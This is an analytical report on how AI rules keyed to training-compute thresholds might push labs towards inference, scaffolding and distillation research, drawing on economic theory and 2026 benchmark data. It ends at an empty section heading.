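# How rules fixed to today's capability proxies shape which research directions AI labs pursue

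## The rules, what they count, and three ways a lab can respond

Governments that regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. Most set a threshold for how much computation a developer used to train the model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on duties such as safety testing, incident reports or a published plan for handling risk. Few or no duties apply below the threshold. Training computation is a capability proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what a model can do. A rule's trigger is the test that decides whether a model or company falls under the rule.

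Training is only one source of a model's abilities, and developers choose how much to rely on each source. A rule that counts only one source gives an AI lab some reason to rely more on the others, and possibly to research them more.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, which is called an order of magnitude, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

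A developer trains a model by running it on a huge body of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. A language model's first and largest training run, pre-training, consists mostly of predicting the next word in a text. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for estimating it for large language models of the usual design, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. One of their examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25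 FLOP at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

Post-training is any training after that first large run. A developer might fine-tune a model on several thousand legal questions with good answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for writing code that passes tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that sets out the case for using training compute as a trigger, estimates that many such improvements help as much as five times more training compute would, and some as much as more than twenty times, though making them takes far less compute than that.

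Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference compute is the number of operations this takes. A one-word answer needs little. Writing ten pages of reasoning before answering, or answering the same question a hundred times so that a program can keep the best attempt, needs much more but can improve the result. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with, without changing the model's parameters. In a coding agent, for example, a program gives the model a bug report, runs the code it writes, returns the error messages and lets it try again.

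Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab might have its largest model write a million worked solutions to mathematics problems and then train a smaller model on them.

Inference compute can therefore replace some training compute. Researchers have to measure the exchange rate, meaning how many orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute at equal performance.

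### Why legislators count training compute

Legislators care about capability, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Tests of finished models also miss abilities, including some that appear only after a developer fine-tunes the model or a user finds a better way to prompt it.

Training compute avoids the timing problem, and it has tracked capability reasonably well. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law: as training compute rises along with data and model size, a model's error on data it has never seen falls smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then performance jumped. (Some researchers put such jumps down to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* answers that all-or-nothing is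 often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong.)

The remaining arguments are practical. Every developer needs training compute, and it can be measured, so a regulator need not exercise judgement over it. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive enough that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. California included several of these considerations in its law. Officials who review the definition each year must consider whether a developer can know in advance that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it.

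A fixed compute threshold can miss specialised models that are dangerous despite being very small. When researchers turned MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, towards finding toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. The article recommends using the threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and building in a way to update it.

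### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold and the largest fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

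Those duties have applied since August 2025. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, became possible a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

American law on frontier models comes from the states, and California moved first with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue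 must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025).

New York and Illinois copied the design, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a single template. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave the RAISE Act its present form. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The state opened registration in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration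 Portal* (2026). Illinois added a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the country according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois dates in the table below come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rule | What it counts | Main duties | Computation after release | Status, December 2026 |
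|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP across pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning; Commission can designate models below the line | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Not counted | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, a binding risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Not counted | In force since January 2026 |
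| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Close to California's, with 72-hour incident reports and registration of large developers | Not counted | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Close to California's, with a yearly outside audit of large developers | Not counted | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, test results and safety measures | Not counted | Revoked in 2025 |

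The fourth column matters most for research. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none of them attaches obligations to inference. A model that reasons for an hour over each question has the same compute total for legal purposes as an identical model that answers at once.

The European Commission does count some inference that happens during development. If a provider uses a model to generate training data and keeps that data private, the computation used to generate it counts, including for material that is later discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. In distillation, the computation used to train the stronger "parent" model need not count towards the smaller model's total. New York legislators' earlier definition of a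 frontier model explicitly included models made by distillation, as the National Law Review noted, but the amended definition has no such clause.

In Europe, a provider below the 10^25 threshold may still face designation, but in the three states the threshold alone determines what counts as a frontier model, until a legislature changes it. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and lowering the state's threshold to 10^25 was already in dispute in 2026.

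### Accounting, product, research

Suppose a lab expects its next model to land slightly over one of these lines and would rather it did not.

The easiest response is to change the accounting. Suppose a provider in Europe has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 3 × 10^24 went into generating private training data. Computation used to generate *publicly accessible* synthetic data need not count. If the provider publishes the data, the total drops to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, although the model has not changed. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25.

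A lab can also change the product. It can stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 under a 10^26 line, train a smaller model, or release a distilled model and hold back the large one. If enough developers do this, an unusual number of firms or products will fall just on the lightly regulated side of the threshold, a pattern called bunching. A lab that settles for a weaker model isn't evading the rule, because it has reduced the risk the law addresses. Threshold gaming means altering the product or its accounting to stay under the line while keeping the capability that legislators wanted the rule to cover.

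Ansari lists four techniques for this, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The rules address some of these. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train reused weights, and the state laws count later modifications together with the original training run. Heavy inference is still available because it adds nothing to the count.

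Finally, a lab can change its research programme. Research redirection here means a lasting change, caused by a rule, in which technical problems a lab works on. An example is a lab moving its best people from pre-training to long reasoning for several years because training carries legal duties and reasoning does not. Relying on inference to keep a single model under 10^26 is a product decision, not redirection. Redirection is harder to undo than the other two responses because, even if a regulator quickly rewrites a counting rule, the techniques a lab has already discovered remain available, and labs the law never reached can copy them. Redirection also weakens the proxy, since every advance in getting capability without more training makes training compute a poorer guide to capability.

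Redirection is also the hardest of the three responses to establish, because doing so requires knowing what the lab would have done without the rule. Labs already have commercial reasons to work on inference, scaffolding and distillation, since some customers will pay for better answers and small models are cheaper to serve. One would expect a surge of work on reasoning after 2023 whether the executive order had pushed labs towards it or had never existed. A shift would be better evidence if it began when a rule did, or if it appeared in labs the rule covers but not in similar labs it doesn't cover. Better still would be a choice that makes no sense without the rule, such as halting a run just under the rule's threshold when more training was the cheapest way to get the performance the lab wanted.

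Labs also seem to have little incentive to change their research to avoid the American state rules. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that the heavier duties cover. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing risk frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little to what they do and gives them little reason to reorganise their research. Europe's fine of 3% of turnover is more serious, and its mandatory evaluations cost more than a transparency report. If current rules do redirect research, Europe's threshold is the more likely cause.

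Two questions remain. The first is whether labs put more work into things the rules don't count than they otherwise would have. The second is how the rules affect safety research. The laws that set the thresholds also require risk assessments, evaluations and audits. These requirements could lead labs to do safety work they would not have done otherwise (crowding in). They could also take up the time of people who would have been doing more useful safety research (crowding out).

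The counting rules also slightly affect safety work. In Europe, computation spent purely on evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) is left out of the total, so more testing never moves a provider closer to the threshold. But the Commission counts any computation that updates a model's parameters, including training it to refuse dangerous requests, even if the update makes the model safer without making it more capable.

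## What economic theory predicts

Economists have modeled how people respond when employers, tax authorities or central planners steer them by a number that captures only part of what matters. Four of these models are relevant to compute thresholds. In three, a lab has some reason, though often a weak one, to move effort away from whatever a rule counts. In the fourth, a lab that expects the rule to change in response to its progress does less of the research behind that progress, or hides it.

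### When a rule counts only part of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Standard tests measure basic skills fairly well but are poor measures of curiosity or clear writing. Supporters of test-based pay thought it would make teachers work harder. Critics thought teachers would stop teaching whatever the tests left out, and preferred a fixed salary.

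In the model, a teacher divides effort between measured and unmeasured teaching, and extra effort of either kind has a personal cost. The school values both but can pay only for what it can measure. Teachers do some unmeasured teaching anyway, because they don't dislike all work. If the test has no random error, the best reward for a unit of measured teaching is:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from one more unit of measured and unmeasured teaching, respectively. C₂₂ is the rate at which unmeasured teaching becomes harder for the teacher as they do more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes harder as they do more measured teaching. Dividing C₁₂ by C₂₂ gives how much unmeasured teaching each extra unit of measured teaching displaces. The school should therefore pay for what it gains from measured teaching, minus the value of the unmeasured teaching it loses.

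Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 10 to the school and a unit of higher-order thinking is worth 12. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is 4. If it displaces a full unit, the best reward is −2, and the school should discourage test preparation even though it values basic skills. If drilling the basics instead makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

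In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. A house built without attention to detail is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract is a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

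A measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in the result, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. This can happen in different ways. A teacher who drills students for the test changes what they learn. A ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, changed only the scores when she passed the answers to her geography classes in 1989. Labs can likewise change the product or just the accounting.

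A compute threshold reverses the incentive by penalising the measured input, training compute. It does not penalise inference, scaffolding or most distillation. Ansari notes that even the most technically detailed proposal for updating Europe's threshold covers only training and treats enforcement on inference as an open problem.

The effect of a training penalty on reasoning research depends on C₁₂. If the two compete for the same chips and staff, the penalty frees up resources for reasoning. If reasoning methods work better on a model with stronger pre-training, the two are complements, and the penalty discourages both. Labs probably face some of each, because a chip can't do both jobs at once, but a better base model makes each hour of reasoning more useful. The economic model therefore doesn't establish that a training threshold pushes labs towards inference. Somebody would have to measure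 C₁₂ to find out.

For safety work the incentive is positive, as it was for the teacher. The laws require frameworks, evaluations, incident reports and audits, which an official can check. A lab's progress in understanding why its models misbehave is much harder to check. If the same researchers do both, heavier duties will pull them towards the checkable work. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lab with a separate compliance team should lose less safety research than a lab whose researchers write the reports themselves.

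### A jump at the line

In the multitask model, incentives are smooth, so a little more of whatever is measured always earns a little more reward. A threshold instead creates what tax economists call a notch, where the total tax burden jumps when someone crosses it. At a kink, by contrast, only the tax rate on further income changes.

Suppose a country taxes people who earn up to 100,000 at 10% of their whole income, and people who earn more at 15% of theirs. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who works more and earns 104,000 keeps only 88,400. Nobody who understood the system would choose to earn between 100,000 and about 105,900, so economists call this range strictly dominated.

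In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) turned this into a general model. People differ smoothly in earning ability, and each chooses how much to earn by weighing money against effort. Without a notch, earnings would also be spread smoothly. With a notch, everybody who would have earned slightly more than the cutoff drops to it. The most able person who does so is indifferent between earning the cutoff amount and their best alternative above it. Earnings therefore spike at the cutoff, with a gap just above it.

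The gap is at least as wide as the dominated range, and it is wider if people readily adjust their earnings to tax rates. Even people who hardly respond to ordinary tax rates should bunch at a notch, because staying just above it costs them money and gains them nothing. In practice some do stay there, because they don't notice the notch or find adjusting inconvenient. Kleven and Waseem use the number of people left in the gap to estimate how much such frictions reduce the response. They found that most people in the dominated ranges of Pakistan's income tax didn't move.

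Applied to AI, the model predicts bunching just under 10^26 FLOP and a gap just over it. A lab can hit its target more easily than most taxpayers can, because it knows in advance roughly how much compute a training run will use. The model also predicts that labs far above the threshold will not change their behavior. California imposes the same requirements on a developer at 10^27 FLOP as on one at 1.05 × 10^26, if their revenues are similar, so a modest cut in compute would not reduce the larger developer's obligations.

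A legislature could soften the jump by phasing duties in as compute rises. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an early draft by Kleven and Waseem (2012), reports that bunching disappeared where a Pakistani tax reform replaced notches with kinks.

### What it costs to stay under

How far a lab would go to avoid a threshold depends on the cost of replacing the training it forgoes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, a simple and admittedly imperfect method. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

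Suppose the exchange rate between training and inference compute is 1.4, an assumption to check against measurements. A lab that trains with a tenth of the compute then needs 10^1.4, or about 25 times, as much inference compute for the same performance. The lab spends the least when another dollar would buy the same improvement in training or inference, which happens when it spends 1.4 times as much on training as on inference. If it spends 1 unit on inference, it spends 1.4 on training, or 2.4 in all.

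Actual spending on training and inference has been similarly even. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, starts from an earlier statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. Epoch attributes the near-match to the trade-off between training and inference, because a lab that can swap one for the other has reason to spend heavily on both.

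The table gives the cost of cutting training while keeping performance the same. All changes are relative to the original 2.4 units. The last column shows the case where research has lowered the exchange rate to 1.0 without changing the original plan's performance.

| Cut in training | Inference needed at a rate of 1.4 | Change in total cost at 1.4 | Change in total cost at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
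| By 10% | 1.16 units | +0.8% | −1.2% |
| By half | 2.64 units | +39% | +12.5% |
| Threefold | 4.66 units | +113% | +44% |
| Tenfold | 25.1 units | about +950% | about +320% |

Small cuts to training compute add little to a lab's total costs because the lab starts at the cheapest mix of training and inference, where the savings on training almost offset the extra spending on inference. The added cost grows roughly with the square of the cut at first, and large cuts soon become prohibitively expensive.

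To compare this with the burden of a law, suppose a lab budgets $1 billion to train and run a model, and its cheapest plan is 11% above a threshold. A 10% cut would bring it under the threshold and cost about $8 million. If the law's duties would cost the lab more than that in staff time, delay and legal risk, it should make the cut. If they would cost $1 million, which is also California's maximum fine for a violation, the lab should accept a cut of no more than about 4%. Even duties costing $100 million would justify a cut of only about 30%.

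A lab that wanted three times the threshold would have to spend an extra $1.1 billion to stay under it. Complying with a law that mainly requires reports and a published plan can't plausibly cost that much. Disclosure laws should therefore affect only models near the threshold.

An outright ban is different because a lab can't pay to exceed the limit. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, discusses an international agreement proposed by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A lab whose cheapest plan uses 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its training compute a hundredfold. Matching the original performance would then cost about 260 times as much at an exchange rate of 1.4, or about 42 times as much at a rate of 1.0. The exchange rate is unlikely to stay constant over such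 a wide range, and past some point no amount of inference may make up for missing training, but the lab would have a very strong incentive to find ways to lower the rate.

The threshold's effect in this example also depends on how much a model will be used. A lab pays for training once but for inference at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* weighs this recurring cost against the falling price of any given level of capability. With an exchange rate of 1.4, a lab that expects ten times as many questions should use about 2.6 times as much training to answer them equally well. The same threshold therefore restricts a popular model more than one that only has to answer a few questions. This is a problem for laws aimed at catastrophic misuse, where a few very good answers may be all that somebody needs.

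### When an input becomes dearer

So far the lab has chosen among known techniques. A rule redirects research only if it changes which techniques the lab tries to discover. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for example, they work on machines that save labour.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models how two opposing effects shape which input profit-seeking inventors choose to make more productive. A price effect draws them to the scarce input, because what it produces sells for more. A market-size effect draws them to the abundant input, because the invention can be used with more of it. The market-size effect is stronger when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change, is above 1, and the price effect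 is stronger when it is below 1.

If a strict cap makes training compute scarce and labs can easily substitute inference compute, the market-size effect dominates and research goes into getting more out of inference. If they can't easily substitute it, the price effect dominates and research goes into getting more out of each training operation, through better algorithms or data. In both cases, capability grows faster than the training compute that the law caps. The worked example adds logarithms, which implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. At that value the two effects cancel, so the example can't show which kind of research would gain more.

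*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts an earlier hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged, an exchange rate of 1.0. Suppose a lab starts at 1.4 and research could improve its rate to 1.0. Without any rule, the lab would move to the mix with the lowest total, 1.18 units each of training and inference, and its total would fall only from 2.40 to 2.37. If a ban held its training to a third of the original amount, the same improvement would cut its total from 5.12 to 3.47.

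On a $1 billion budget, that makes the discovery worth about $14 million without the ban and $690 million with it. Part of this gap comes from assuming that the discovery does nothing for the original plan, whereas real advances in reasoning would help unregulated labs too. The 44% in the table also depends on the starting point. A threefold cut in training adds 67% when measured from the new cheapest mix. Still, a binding limit can make research very profitable that would otherwise barely pay for itself.

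Present laws don't impose such a limit. Hicks's argument applies only if additional training becomes more expensive. A lab that plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP owes California the same reports if it uses 6 × 10^26, so the extra training costs no more than it did before the law. The lab has no new reason to economise unless it hopes to get below the threshold. Even then, if compliance costs $10 million per model, the law adds at most $10 million per model to the value of research that gets a model below the threshold, whereas a ban sets no such ceiling.

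### When the line follows the lab

These predictions assume a fixed threshold, but California reviews its definition every year and the European Commission can designate capable models that fall below its threshold. A lab that shows how much it can do with little training may therefore prompt regulators to apply the rule to it.

Soviet-style planners set a factory's target for next year partly by this year's output, so a manager who did well could expect a harder target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a factory manager who weighs the reward for producing more now against tougher targets later, when the planner updates targets by a known formula.

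Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole dropped that assumption in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). Their factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only its managers know which. The planner sets a payment scheme, observes output, revises its estimate of the factory's efficiency and sets a new scheme for the second period. An efficient factory earns a surplus only while the planner thinks it may be inefficient. Its managers may therefore produce as little as an inefficient factory would, giving up some reward in the first period to keep easier terms in the second. To get them to reveal that the factory is efficient, the planner may have to pay more in the first period than it would if there were no second.

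The planner would do better by promising in advance how the terms will change. Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners don't: a successor may not honour the promise, a complete plan is hard to write, and new information keeps arriving. Legislatures have the same difficulties. Tirole and Laffont (1988) extended the analysis to a principal who sees only an agent's costs or profits and can't separate the effects of ability and effort.

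AI labs naturally have a reason to hide efficiency gains. A lab that uses 10^25 operations to train a model that performs as well as a 10^26 one has shown officials that their compute threshold is too high. The ratchet model predicts that the lab will delay such work or keep the results quiet. Labs can have a similar reason to hold back on safety commitments. Major developers were already publishing risk frameworks when California made them compulsory, so a lab that had foreseen this would have had a reason to promise less.

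Competition can encourage firms to innovate even when they expect the regulator to respond with a stricter standard. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, studied a regulator who announces an environmental standard, watches firms develop ways to meet it, and then revises it. A monopolist holds back on innovation because success brings a stricter standard. A firm with rivals may instead innovate to bring about a stricter standard, which hurts its rivals more if it can comply more cheaply than they can. Whirlpool, for example, invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. Puller even finds that a regulator who can't commit to a standard may get more clean technology than one who can.

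In Puller's model, innovation only lowers the cost of compliance. The closest equivalent for AI is better evaluation and safety tooling, not research on reasoning. A lab that can test its models cheaply could gain from a law requiring every lab to test, and the prospect of that gain would encourage more safety work. However, a lab gains little from drawing attention to its skill at getting capability from inference.

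### Where the predictions conflict

Induced innovation and the ratchet effect lead to the most sharply opposed predictions. Under a binding limit, Hicks and Acemoglu would expect more research into whatever the rule leaves out, while Freixas and colleagues would expect a lab that fears a revision to hold that research back. Rivalry between labs probably favours doing the research. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without competition and almost none once competition was introduced. However, a lab under pressure to keep up can still decline to publish. The most likely compromise is that labs do the research but disclose less of it, which would make redirection harder for outsiders to detect.

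Racing also weakens the case for small cuts. The worked example assumes that a lab can buy all the inference it needs. A lab short of chips would have to accept slightly worse performance instead. If most customers choose whichever model is best, a small loss of performance could cost far more than $8 million.

The calculations leave out reputation. A lab that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations may appear to be avoiding scrutiny, while one that crosses the threshold can present itself as a leader that accepts oversight. For a company that sells to banks and governments, either effect could outweigh the cost of a transparency report.

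Of the factors this theory omits, uncertainty about future rules is the hardest to judge. A research programme takes years to pay off, and a legislature could start counting inference compute before then, so a lab has reason not to build its plans around today's definition. But expecting a rule can also change research. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-plant exhaust and found that both anticipated and existing regulation stimulated invention. If AI labs respond similarly, their research could shift while a bill is still being debated, and comparing the years before and after the law took effect would miss part of the change.

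## How far inference, scaffolding and distillation can replace training compute

A threshold on training compute gives a lab reason to change its research only if inputs the threshold doesn't count are good substitutes for training. Measurements suggest they are partial substitutes. Extra inference can usually replace one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and distillation somewhat less than one. Better algorithms save another order of magnitude every one to three years. Scaffolding also helps, but researchers measure its effect in benchmark points, which don't convert readily into training compute.

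### Trading training for inference

Most estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference compute go back to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote in 2023. They gathered results on techniques that let a developer use more of one kind of compute and less of the other, and fitted curves showing which combinations perform equally well.

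One set of results came from AlphaCode, which writes many candidate programs for each competition problem. When it could submit only ten of them, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, because the filter that chose the ten didn't always pick the best. Up to that point, increasing inference compute by about 1.45 orders of magnitude could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. When a test could check every candidate, one success was enough, so more attempts kept helping. In that case, the fitted curve implied that six orders of magnitude more inference compute could save four orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that figure, because the curve ran well beyond the data and performance levelled off in a similar test of a mathematics model.

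One study varied how many positions agents playing the board game Hex searched before each move. Among weak agents, 1.6 orders of magnitude more search could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Near perfect play, search could no longer replace training because agents needed plenty of both.

For most language tasks, they expected one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Tasks that break into a sequence of steps allow a better trade, with two to three orders of inference replacing two of training. Where checking answers automatically takes little compute, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests, five to six orders of inference might replace three to four of training. They did not expect even the first of these trades to work for questions that depend on a specific fact.

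Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turned such estimates into an argument about the law, with a rule of thumb for how capable a model becomes when it gets more inference:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

The 0.7 means that it takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8, so the model should perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would still fall below every current threshold, although a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would exceed them all.

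Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described two ways inference could replace training compute. A developer or customer could amplify a finished model at deployment, perhaps by using 100,000 times the usual inference on a few important tasks. Or a lab could privately use the amplified model to produce training data for its successor.

The main obstacle to amplification at deployment is that performance levels off. A model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord noted that labs were working on this, and that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Even so, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, softened the essay's earlier warning that inference could "derail" governance by training compute, saying instead that it would "complicate" it. Ord added that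 the most capable models would probably still be those with a lot of training compute, because they also benefit from extra inference.

That last point limits what a lab gains by staying under a threshold. With enough inference, its model may match what larger models could do when they answered quickly, but it won't match larger models that reason for equally long. A law meant to cover the most capable models would therefore still cover them. A law meant to cover any model with a specific capability, such as helping design a pathogen, has a bigger problem, because a model under the threshold could reach that capability by reasoning for longer.

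### What the 2026 data show

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in recent models by combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs many models on the same benchmarks and records how many tokens they generate. The main analysis used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

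Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by training compute, then split each group into eight bands by number of tokens. Averaging the ten best scores in each band gave one curve per level of training compute, showing how performance rises with tokens. The exchange rate comes from comparing the token counts at which two curves reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

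The post puts this gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or closer to 1.2 orders. On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about one order of magnitude more tokens to match those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

Counting tokens also overstates how much more inference compute a smaller model needs, because it does less arithmetic for each token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for a single inference grows with the square root of training compute. If that held here, each token from the 10^24 model would take about a third as much compute, and the smaller model would need only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Real models often depart from the rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b,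 but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. With that ratio, the exchange rate on GPQA Diamond would be about 1.0. The cost example in the previous section assumed an exchange rate of 1.4, so it may overstate the cost of staying under a threshold.

These figures are imprecise because the curves compare groups of different models. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in two bands nominally one order apart could differ by half an order to one and a half. The models also come from different labs and years. If the best 10^24 models are recent ones that reason at length, and some of the 10^25 models are older ones that answer at once, the comparison counts gains from better training methods as gains from inference. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Finally, OpenAI's o1 already scored 77% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, so the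 rate at today's frontier could be quite different from the rate at 70%.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since the same company released them on the same day. Users can set both to low or high reasoning effort, and Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model's score rose from low to high, relative to the growth in tokens. By this measure, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, and perhaps on those with longer tasks.

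If that pattern is general, letting both models reason for longer widens the gap between them on hard tasks, so inference is a poor substitute for training where a lab would most want one. One passage of the post says that substitution works best on hard, long tasks, but the comparison suggests the opposite. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one pair of models with two settings each.

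Returns to inference diminished in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, except on the long-document test, could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The data don't show whether the exchange rate between training and inference compute is changing, which is what a regulator would most need to know. They also leave out repeated attempts, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

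Falling prices make it easier over time to substitute inference for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index was falling 73-fold a year, or 27-fold excluding the tier distorted by the very expensive o1. At those rates, an inference bill that had grown 14-fold would return to its original size in seven to ten months. Epoch AI objected similarly to Ord's view that inference is a lasting burden. Labs above the threshold benefit from the same falling prices, so they help a lab below it reach a fixed level of ability but don't help it catch up.

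### Teaching a model to reason

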